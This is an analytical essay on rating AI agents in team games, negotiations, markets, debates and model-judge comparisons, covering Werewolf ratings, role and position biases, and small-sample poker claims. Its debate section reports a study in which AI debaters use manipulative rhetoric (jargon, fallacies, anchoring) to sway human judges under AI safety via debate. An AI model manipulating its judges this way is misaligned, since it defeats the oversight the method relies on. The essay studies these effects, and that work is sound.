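A group Elo rating typically treats a team as a single player whose rating is the average of its members' ratings. After a game, every member of the winning team gains the same number of points. One game's result does not show which member contributed most to the win, so the method relies on reshuffling the teams over many games.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of online games, keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. An agent's performance in a game is its skill plus random noise, with standard deviation β. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher sum wins:

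$$P(T_1 \text{ beats } T_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_{i\in T_1}\mu_i - \sum_{j\in T_2}\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{all}}(\sigma^2+\beta^2)}}\right)$$

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Ratings change more after a surprising result, and they change most for agents whose ratings are uncertain, so a newcomer can gain more than an established teammate from the same win. OpenSkill is an open-source alternative that also adds up members' skills but uses simpler update formulas.

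All three methods give an agent a single rating across all roles, so a model that is an excellent Seer and a poor Werewolf gets a rating in between. They also assume that teammates' skills combine in the same way on any team, although a Seer's discovery helps little if nobody believes it.

Adding teammates' skills causes a further problem when the teams have different sizes. MindGames started every agent at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. With those values and TrueSkill's usual noise setting, six new agents on the village side have a total skill of 150 and two new Werewolves have 50, so the formula predicts a village win more than 99.9% of the time. The ratings would therefore barely change after a village win but change drastically after a Werewolf win. Averaging the skills avoids this, but it predicts an even game whenever the agents are equally skilled, which is also wrong if the rules favour one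 side.

An evaluator could instead fit a regression with a side term α and a separate skill *s* for each agent in each role:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{village wins})}{P(\text{Werewolves win})} = \alpha + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{village}} s_{i,\,\text{role}(i)} - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{Werewolves}} s_{j,\,\text{Werewolf}}$$

This adjusts for the strength of teammates and opponents as well as for the role. It still assumes that skills add up.

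### Rating as a game between models and roles

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the evaluation itself as a game. It considers leaderboards where users submit prompts and models compete to give the better answer. In the paper's simulations, adding whichever new model had the highest Elo rating produced models that specialised in the skills most common among the prompts, whereas adding the model with the highest game-theoretic rating led to progress on a wider range of skills.

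The rating game has three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. The king and the rebel each gain when their own model gives the better answer. The prompt player gains whenever one answer is better than the other, so it looks for prompts that separate the models.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replace the prompts with Werewolf roles. Their procedure has five steps:

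1. For each model *a* and role *r*, calculate *v*(*a*, *r*), the share of games the model won in that role.
2. Set up a game in which one player chooses a role and two others each choose a model, *a* and *b*.
3. Pay the player who chose *a* the margin *v*(*a*, *r*) − *v*(*b*, *r*), pay the player who chose *b* the opposite, and pay the role player the size of the margin, ignoring its sign.
4. Find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for drawing a role and two models together, such that no player who sees only its own part of the draw would gain by choosing something else. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible.
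5. Rate each model by its average margin against the rivals and roles drawn from the equilibrium.

If *x*(*r*, *b*) is the probability of drawing role *r* and rival *b*, the rating is

$$R(a) = \sum_r \underbrace{\sum_b x(r,b)\,\bigl[v(a,r)-v(b,r)\bigr]}_{\text{contribution of role } r}$$

The two Werewolf players compared earlier make a small example. A wins 50% of its games as a Werewolf and 60% on the village side, while B wins 40% and 66%. For simplicity, the role player chooses between just these two sides. When the chosen models differ, it prefers Werewolf, which separates them by 10 points instead of 6. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is then:

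| Role and rival drawn | Probability | A's margin | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, against A | 30.3% | 0 | −10 |
| Werewolf, against B | 19.2% | +10 | 0 |
| Village, against A | 18.5% | 0 | +6 |
| Village, against B | 32.0% | −6 | 0 |

A's contributions are +1.9 points as a Werewolf and −1.9 on the village side, for a rating of zero. B's are −3.0 and +1.1, for a rating of −1.9. A therefore ranks first, although B would win more games if roles were dealt at random. The method weights roles by how well they separate the models rather than by how often they occur.

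Zero is the highest rating possible at an exact equilibrium of this game, because a player could gain by always choosing a model with a positive rating. A negative rating therefore means that a model falls short of the best choices available, not that it harms its team.

The choice of equilibrium can change the ranking. In the example, another equilibrium has both model players always choosing B and the role player always choosing the village side, since none of them would gain by changing alone. B would then rank first. Liu and colleagues discourage such equilibria by penalising the rebel for choosing the king's model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the maximum-entropy rule, which always selects the same equilibrium from the same win rates.

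They also adjust for uncertainty before solving the game, by replacing each comparison of two win rates with the probability that one would exceed the other if both varied randomly. The published formula uses the spread of a single game's result (about 50 percentage points) rather than the much smaller uncertainty of a win rate over thousands of games. It turns a 10-point gap into a probability of about 56%, however many games were played. The final ratings are therefore not simple differences in win rate.

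### Copies of an agent

Suppose model X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. All three have an average win rate of 50%. If someone enters a copy of Z, Y's average rises to 53.3% because it now has two opponents it usually beats, and X's falls to 46.7% because it has two it usually loses to. The ranking changes even though no model plays differently. A developer could exploit this by entering several copies of an opponent that its own model beats.

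Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings to prevent this. A model's deviation gain is how much a player would raise its average payoff by always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium. Their algorithm finds the equilibrium that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the models with that gain, and repeats this for the others. A copy has the same gain as the original, so it cannot change the largest gain. X, Y and Z would all be rated zero before and after the copy entered. Marris and colleagues also prove that a model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

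An ordinary maximum-entropy equilibrium does not have this protection. If it spreads probability evenly over two options, each gets one half. Adding three copies of one option raises that option's combined share to four fifths. Liu and colleagues solve this with a modified entropy that accounts for similarity between options, but Game Arena's description of its Werewolf ratings mentions only ordinary entropy. The Werewolf pool includes two Gemini 3 models, two Claude 4.5 models and two versions of Grok 4. These are not exact copies, but adding or removing a closely related model could shift the other models' ratings.

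### Eight models at Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied the method to 31,472 games among eight models. The table also includes Elo ratings that they calculated by counting every winner in a game as having beaten every loser.

| Model | Net rating | 95% interval | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 116 to 132 |
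| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | fixed |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first, and its interval includes zero, as expected for the best model at an equilibrium. The order of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is uncertain, as is the order of the two Grok models. On the Elo scale, Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads GPT-5 mini by 151 points, compared with 800 in Game Arena chess. One player among eight has much less influence on the result than one player of two.

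Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made negative contributions as the Seer, and GPT-5 mini made negative contributions in every role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that Sonnet and Grok had trouble sharing what they had learned without attracting suspicion. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 3,900 games as the Seer, enough to measure its win rate in that role to within 1.6 percentage points. However, the published intervals cover only the total ratings, so the strength of the evidence for each role is unclear. The report also describes Gemini 3 Flash Preview as contributing positively in every role, which is inconsistent with its negative total.

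Group Elo, OpenSkill and the game-theoretic method gave broadly consistent rankings. The game-theoretic ratings had tighter intervals, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the other two methods separated the top models poorly. Two voting methods and the Elo ratings in the table ranked all eight models in the same order as the game-theoretic ratings.

Widths on different scales are hard to compare, so it is more useful to compare which models each method separates. The net ratings separate Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, better than the Elo ratings in the table do. The Elo ratings better separate the two Gemini models from each other, and Sonnet from Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The overall ranking hardly depends on the method, so the main benefit of the game-theoretic method here is the breakdown by role.

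The agreement makes sense because randomly assigned roles, teammates and opponents even out over tens of thousands of games. The game-theoretic method starts from raw win rates and does not adjust for teammates or opponents, so its results could be badly biased on a public server where strong agents tend to meet one another. Small samples are also a problem. In samples of 1,000 games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of two cycles, in which A led B, B led C and C led A, compared with 0.05 in samples of the full size.

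They also estimated how a team's win rate would change if one model replaced another. Switching to Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. GPT-5 mini and both Grok models were generally weak teammates, while the value of the Claude models depended more on the role. The published formula has the opposite sign from what the accompanying explanation implies.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to rate pairs of models as partners, but the results were inconclusive. They suggest that missing data may be partly responsible, because 48% of the comparisons between pairs had no games. But most of those comparisons were impossible, since their method excludes any two pairs that share a model. Only about 8% of the possible comparisons were missing, so the pairs may have been too similar to separate.

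Scoring each agent's own actions would avoid having to divide a team result. In Game Arena, though, such measures barely distinguished the models. All had an identification precision of around 65%, and key roles survived about half the time for most models. A player's actions may not reflect its skill, because votes often follow the group, players may hide what they know, and sacrificing the Seer is sometimes the right move. Votes were more informative in He and colleagues' tests, which covered a wider range of models. As villagers, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its day votes against a Werewolf and Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16%, compared with 43% for random voting. Such measures can identify weak players but may not be able to rank strong ones.

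### Deception and detection

*MINDGAMES* reports role advantages centred on zero for Codenames. In that game, each team has a spymaster who gives clues and an operative who guesses, and the two win or lose together. Spymasters and operatives must therefore win equally often across all games, however different their jobs are. The result shows that neither team had a consistent advantage, but it cannot show that the two jobs are equally difficult.

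The mafia's advantage in Secret Mafia could reflect skill at deceiving as well as the rules and other players' errors. Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia, so the high win rate does not demonstrate skill at lying. One team reported that splitting its agent into separate parts for assessing the situation and choosing an action improved its results ninefold as village and 2.5-fold as mafia, possibly because agents had more room to improve at detection.

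Separate ratings for deception and detection are more useful than a single rating for the whole game, but they are easy to misread. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing *Among Us*, cites earlier work that measured a "Deception Elo" and found that reasoning models often deceive better than they detect deception. Because Elo scales have arbitrary zero points, a model rated 1100 for deception and 1000 for detection, on scales with the same average, is further ahead of the other models at deceiving, but is not necessarily better at deceiving than at detecting in absolute terms.

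He and colleagues rated GPT-5-mini higher at detection than at deception in The Resistance. GPT-5-mini and the other two GPT models proposed mission teams containing a Spy 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for random choices, which helps explain the difference.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) measures deception in Mafia games by having a separate language model read the game records and try to name the two mafia players. The less often it succeeds, the better the mafia's deception. This measure can compare games played by language models with games played by people. Because it doesn't use wins, it doesn't depend on whether the mafia's opponents vote sensibly. However, the score depends on which model does the detecting, and it covers the two mafia players together rather than individually.

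### Holding one side's model fixed

An evaluator can keep the opponents constant by using the same model on one side of every game. In *MultiAgentBench*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025) always had GPT-4o play the Werewolves and varied the model on the village side. They scored only the villagers because the benchmark is about cooperation, which they consider more important to the village's success than to the Werewolves'.

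The evaluation used 100 positions saved from games that GPT-4o had played against itself. In one test, each model took over the village side for a single day and night, with tasks such as protecting the Seer or voting out a Werewolf. In the other, it played on from the end of the first night until one side won. Starting from saved positions reduces differences in luck between models, much as duplicate deals do. The last column below is calculated from the published overall scores, which average the share of tasks completed and the full-game win rate.

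| Model on the village side | Daily tasks completed | Villagers' net points per day | Implied full-game win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5% | +0.28 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.4% | −1.07 | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | −1.42 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | −1.21 | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | −0.73 | 9% |

Four of these older models almost always lost, so it is hard to tell from their win rates which is better. A weaker opponent would have separated them more clearly. Scores on the daily tasks vary more, but they are a poor measure of how often a model wins. For example, the two 70B models completed nearly the same share of tasks, while their implied win rates were 35% and 3%.

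The design also measures success against only one opponent, because GPT-4o was the only model to play the Werewolves. A model that recognised GPT-4o's habits could score well without being good at catching other models. For the same reason, the benchmark can't compare how well models deceive.

Holding one side fixed works especially well for testing a change to an agent. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide after playing Werewolf against itself, then gave the guide to one side while unaided copies played the other. Over 60 games on each side, the guide raised the Werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%, which is unlikely to be luck. It raised the villagers' win rate from 63% to 72%, but that smaller gain could be luck. A guide that the model wrote from the rules alone lowered the Werewolves' win rate to 18% and the villagers' to 40%. Since both sides used the same model and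 the deals matched those of the unaided games, the guide is the most likely cause of the large changes.

### When the pool changes

In a team game, an agent's teammates and opponents both come from the pool, so a change of pool can affect each role differently. Suppose weak newcomers fill a quarter of the other seats in Werewolf, and each lowers its side's win rate by 3 percentage points. An unchanged agent on the village side has five teammates and two opponents, so its win rate falls by 0.25 × 3 × (5 − 2), or about 2 points. As a werewolf, it has one teammate and six opponents, so its win rate rises by 0.25 × 3 × (6 − 1), or about 4 points. The agent would appear to have become better at deceiving others and worse at spotting werewolves.

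Game-theoretic ratings also depend on which models are in the pool, because they measure how far a model falls short of the best choices there. Adding a stronger model can lower the ratings of models that play exactly as before.

MindGames provides a real comparison across pools, though only from its three games other than Secret Mafia. The team In2AI entered the same eight-billion-parameter model in two divisions. Its average TrueSkill rating was 34.2 in the division for small models and 38.0 in the one with no size limit. Luck may explain some of the difference, but a difference in the model's skill cannot.

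The organisers have since released a fixed set of opponents for testing new agents. The opponents' ratings stay frozen, so agents tested months apart face the same standard. The four chosen for Secret Mafia were highly ranked and had forfeit rates of 0% to 9%, compared with 33% for one lower-ranked agent. Developers could still tune a new agent to beat these four without improving its play against others.

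A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against this set, with roles in their natural proportions. That is enough to measure its overall win rate to within about 10 percentage points. It plays only 32 of those games as mafia and 16 as the detective, so the margins for its win rates in those roles are about 17 and 25 points.

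## Position effects in negotiations, markets and debates

Agents that negotiate, trade or debate also occupy unequal positions. One sells and the other buys, one offer arrives before another, and one debater speaks first. These contests lack an obvious score, so the evaluator has to choose a fair measure before comparing agents.

### Buyers and sellers

A price alone does not show who bargained well. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. At a price of $75, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25, each measured from that side's private limit. The seller therefore gets 37.5% of the $40 between the limits, and the buyer gets 62.5%. If the seller's limit had been $74, the same price would have given the seller only about 4% of the available gain.

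Dividing by the gap also puts large and small deals on one scale. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built one set of negotiations from Amazon price histories, and the middle half of the gaps ran from $10 to $64. An agent that bought where the gaps were wide would gain more dollars than an equally skilled agent that sold where they were narrow. However, one dollar is 10% of a $10 gap but less than 2% of a $64 gap, so deals with the narrowest gaps can have a large effect on the average share.

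The cleanest way to separate a model's skill from the advantage of its role is to repeat a negotiation with the same limits but the roles swapped. Suppose model A gets 65% of the gain when it sells to model B, and 45% when it buys from B. A averages 55% and B averages 45%, so A leads by 10 points. Sellers average 60% and buyers average 40%, so selling is worth 20 points more than buying. In the first negotiation alone, A leads by 30 points, 20 of which come from being the seller.

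In the main test, Zhang and colleagues had 13 language models negotiate 1,800 times each, half as buyer and half as seller, with each side opening equally often. Every model faced the same seeded limits and the same opponent, a program that set its offers by formula and used GPT-5.2 to put them into words. Differences between the models' scores therefore cannot come from the role, the opening move or the opponent.

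Claude Opus 4.6 got the largest share of the available gain, 69.4% (±1.4 points), and GPT-4o-mini got the smallest, 18.9%. A simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer got 38.7%. Most of these differences would not have shown up in a count of deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, more than any other model, but got only 52.2% of the gain.

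These scores average over both roles, so they do not show whether a model bargains better as a buyer or as a seller. The ranking also depends partly on the goods. GLM-5.1 came second in the main test but fifth of 11 models with the Amazon prices.

Instructions can also be a confound. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 supply-chain negotiations with one another. The level of patience requested in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides divided the gain, and the most effective level differed by role and model. If an evaluator tells sellers to hold out but doesn't tell buyers to do the same, the resulting gap may have little to do with either model.

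Holding out also reduces the joint gain, a loss that an agent's share of the gain may not reflect. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the best possible joint gain, depending on the penalty for waiting.

### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches a list, sends messages, receives proposals and pays for one.

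To test the effect of list position, the researchers used three identical businesses and varied only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). Those percentages could come from as few as 15 choices. With 15 choices, an agent choosing at random would have about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the first proposal at least 60% of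 the time, so the weakest result is less secure than the rest. Luck cannot plausibly explain the cases where a model chose the first proposal every time.

This is good evidence that speed wins sales, but weaker evidence that agents give up quality for speed, because customers lost nothing by taking the first proposal if later ones were no better. A separate experiment suggests that accepting early proposals can hurt customers. When their agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals, but they did not test that explanation separately.

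Arrival time is a confound when comparing sellers' agents, because a faster model could outsell a better negotiator by replying first. To avoid this, the market could hold all proposals until a deadline and show them in random order. Speed may also be worth measuring, but as a separate result.

The same problem affects tests of the preferences of customers' agents. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, interprets a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for the first-proposal effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards early options in shopping agents. A correction measured on one model may not suit its successor. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a page, while the official release favoured the top row.

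Anthropic's Project Deal ran the same people's trades with different models. This separates the model's effect from that of the people and their goods, which a comparison between two groups of traders would not do. It does not by itself hold the role or the timing constant. If agents can choose their partners, one early sale changes what everyone else can buy, and two runs can diverge much as replayed poker hands do. Isolating the model's effect would require randomly assigning models to people, reporting results for buying and selling separately, and doing enough runs to average out the order of trades.

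### Speaking order and the side argued

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI agents argue for different answers, and a human judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulative rhetoric can overcome that advantage.

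The researchers generated debates about four detective stories. One side accused the true culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found suspicious. Each side spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to argue, then to rebut. Every story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for 68 in total. The manipulations were extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which means framing the case around the facts presented first. They recruited 400 people to judge one debate each, paid a bonus for correct verdicts, and excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast.

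Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. One side's win is the other's loss, so these four numbers give a debater's win rate in every position:

| Side argued | First, all debates | Second, all debates | First, no manipulation | Second, no manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True culprit | 63% | 41% | 75% | 32% |
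| Innocent suspect | 59% | 37% | 68% | 25% |

Speaking order did not skew the main comparison, because the manipulated side spoke first for 148 judges and second for 149. It won 66.9% of verdicts when it spoke first and 50.3% when it spoke second. The average is 58.6%, so manipulation raised the win rate by 8.6 percentage points over an even 50% (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect would have looked twice as large if the manipulated side had always spoken first, and would have seemed absent if it had always spoken second. The researchers also manipulated each side equally often within each story, so differences between stories largely cancel.

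The 8.6-point figure applies to a filtered set of manipulated debates. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Unfiltered rhetoric might have less effect.

The gap between 63% and 41% is weaker evidence for an effect of speaking order than it looks. The correct side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the gap could partly reflect how hard the stories were. Some were much harder than others. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% for the other two. Those last two differ by 22 points even though the speaking order was the same. Even if order made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that the two easiest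 stories were both ones where the correct side spoke first.

The six language models also judged the four plain debates, but their results showed the opposite pattern. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty. This would require new debates, because the second speaker can respond to the first, so swapping the speeches in a finished transcript would make it incoherent.

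A debater's win rate also depends on which side it argued. Suppose debater X wins 70% of its debates when it defends the truth and 50% when it defends a falsehood, while Y wins 80% and 40%. Both average 60% if they argue each side equally often, but X could appear better if it defended the truth more often than Y did. The average also hides that Y's success depends more on being right, which is the difference that matters for safety. A debater that improves equally on both sides has become more persuasive, but its judges may be no more accurate.

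In the detective debates, the side arguing for the correct answer won only about 51% of verdicts, so having that side gave a debater almost no advantage, at least with these stories and these deliberately plausible suspects. A fair comparison of two debaters would have each argue every question in all four combinations of speaking order and assigned side.

### Swapping two answers before a model judge

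Evaluators often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. These model judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count both verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would then give each contestant one win.

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used position swapping in a tournament of 12 language models acting as therapists. Each model held a session of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1 compared the transcripts in pairs. With swapping alone, the transcript in first position won 56.8% of comparisons, the one in second position won 37.5%, and the rest were ties.

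Swapping positions could not change that split, because it puts each contestant in the favoured position equally often but leaves that position favoured. When a judge chooses the same transcript in both orders, each position gets one win, so the whole 19.3-point difference must come from pairs where the judge's two verdicts disagreed. They therefore disagreed on at least 19% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues then cut the transcripts into stages and interleaved them. The judge read A's first stage, B's first stage, B's second stage, A's second stage, and so on, so neither model always came first. The split narrowed to 47.4% and 46.0%, which is strong evidence that the overall preference for the first position nearly disappeared. It does not show that the judge became consistent, because a judge that contradicts itself would also produce an even split if its contradictions favoured each position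 equally often.

The judge's agreement with two experienced counsellors suggests that it was least reliable when comparing two strong models, where reliability matters most for a ranking. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge scored at least 0.96 when a strong model met a weak one, but only about 0.57 when two strong models met. The counsellors agreed with each other at 0.85 on those harder cases.

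### How often verdicts flip

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their verdict when the order was swapped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

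The position that judges favoured depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A bias measured with one prompt may therefore be reversed with another.

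A worked example shows how swapping can be fair to the contestants while the judge remains unreliable. Suppose A's answer is truly better than B's on 70% of questions. The judge recognises the better answer on half of the questions, and on the other half it picks whichever comes first. With swapping, A wins

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60

A is still correctly ranked ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 147 Elo points to 70. The questions on which the judge contradicts itself give no information about which agent is better, so the evaluator needs about twice as many questions to establish that A is. The individual verdicts are even less reliable than the ranking, because someone who used them to decide which answer to show a user, or to train a model, would be relying on position half the time.

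Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, often increased disagreement between the two orders. Total disagreement rose in six of the eight settings for overall quality, partly because judges called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues got better results when the judge assessed each quality separately, could declare ties and first wrote an analysis of both summaries. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with separate judging alone. However, much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%.

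Some inconsistency in judges' verdicts is unrelated to order. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Answer order varied randomly between trials, so this figure combines position bias with the judge's random variation. It therefore cannot be compared with the reversal rates for the Guardian summaries. One of the two models favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs.

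On average, it took 11 verdicts for the majority to match that of 50 verdicts 95% of the time. Repeated verdicts help only if they are spread evenly over both orders, because 11 verdicts in a single order would average out the random variation but leave the position bias intact.

A judge that gives the same verdict when two answers swap positions can still be wrong, because it may favour a feature of the answer itself, such as length. Swapping cannot reveal a preference for length, since the longer summary is longer in either position. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Afterwards, the slightly longer one won about 57%.

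## Claims distorted by small samples and unequal conditions

Some published claims about AI agents rest on too few games, and others compare agents that played under different conditions. A claim based on too few games is unsupported, but it may still be true. The same applies to the weaknesses by role that Game Arena reported in Werewolf without a margin of error for each role, and to any general Diplomacy ranking based only on games played as France. Unequal conditions can bias a result in a particular direction, and a few experiments have measured the size of that bias.

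### Poker rankings

In 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em for five days in an online event called PokerBattle. They sat at nine-seat tables with a big blind of $20 in play money, and each started with $100,000. OpenAI's o3 won the most. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes this to o3 playing "the most consistent game". The event lasted 3,799 hands, according to the technology site tbreak.

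The published profits are not corrected for luck. The table converts them into big blinds per 100 hands and sets them beside the same models' results in Game Arena's much larger two-player tournament.

| Model | PokerBattle profit | Per 100 hands | Approximate 95% interval | Game Arena, per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $36,691 | +48 | 20 to 76 | +30 (22 to 38) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | +44 | 16 to 72 | +13 (6 to 20) |
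| Grok 4 | $28,796 | +38 | 10 to 66 | +27 (15 to 39) |

The PokerBattle intervals assume a standard deviation of about 8.8 big blinds per hand, the same as in Pluribus's raw results against professionals. On that assumption, all three models probably had an advantage over the table as a whole, but their order is very uncertain. Only 4 big blinds per 100 hands separated o3 from Claude, with a margin of error of about 40. Narrowing the margin to 10 would take about 60,000 hands per model, or 11 weeks at PokerBattle's pace. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 would need about 120,000 hands per model.

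Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes a hand in which Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds, or $10,000, with two queens against o3's two aces. That is more than o3's final lead over either Claude or Grok, so this one pot could have decided the order.

A model's profit may also have depended partly on where it sat relative to Llama 4, the weakest player. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the top three won between them. The other models tried to play more hands against it, which is easier for a player who acts just after it. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the event, warned that 3,800 hands are too few for definitive conclusions about poker.

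Game Arena's results support PokerBattle's ranking of o3 above Claude, but they suggest that Grok 4 is also better than Claude. Game Arena's two-player game requires different skills, so its results are not a direct check on PokerBattle's ranking. That ranking was poorly supported, but nobody has shown that it was distorted. With as few hands as PokerBattle, 3,800 per model, Game Arena's intervals would have been nearly seven times as wide, and only GPT-5 mini's result would have differed clearly from breaking even.

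Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) ranks GPT-5.2 first of 17 models after 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. It describes this as a recovery for OpenAI, because GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below GPT-5. The hands were played in games of 100. Chips carried over from hand to hand within a game, and a model that lost all its chips was out until the next game. The ratings used only the order in which models finished each game, so the 20,000 hands provide only 200 results.

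New models played at least 50 games. Among ten equal players, an average finishing place over 50 games has a margin of error of about 0.8 places, so models with similar averages could easily swap positions. GPT-5.2 was rated 1132 and DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 1090. With TrueSkill's usual noise setting, that gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek about 57% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% takes roughly 200 games that include both models.

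Vals AI tried to control for luck by having the first ten models play ten fixed sequences of cards, each with ten random seatings. Random seating protects against bias, but it removes less luck than it appears to. If each seating was an independent draw, a model would play a given sequence from six or seven different seats on average, and from all ten only about once in 2,800 tries. Ten random seatings leave as much card luck in a model's average as ten fresh sequences would. Rotating every model through all ten seats would have removed much of that luck with the same number of seatings.

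In a later stage of the benchmark, new models replaced another model in existing games and received the same cards. This was a proper duplicate comparison, but it covered only 20% of the card sequences.

GPT-5.2 also came first in the Game Arena tournament, which supports the main result. That tournament included neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1, so it cannot confirm the fall and recovery. Vals AI itself concludes that no model was dominant.

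### Thirty games of battle royale

Jacky Liang of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many language models, had eleven of them play a battle royale, a fighting game that the last survivor wins. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of 30 games (43%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came next with five wins, and three models won none.

If the games were independent, the 95% interval for Grok's win rate would run from 27% to 61%. Eleven players with equal chances of winning would each win about 9% of games, and the probability that any of them would win 13 or more is below one in 50,000. Ordinary sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain Grok's lead.

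The evidence for the rest of the ranking is much weaker. The other ten models shared 17 wins. If they had been equally good, we would expect one or two of them to win nothing, so it is unremarkable that three did. There would also be roughly a one in five chance that at least one of them won five or more games, as Claude did.

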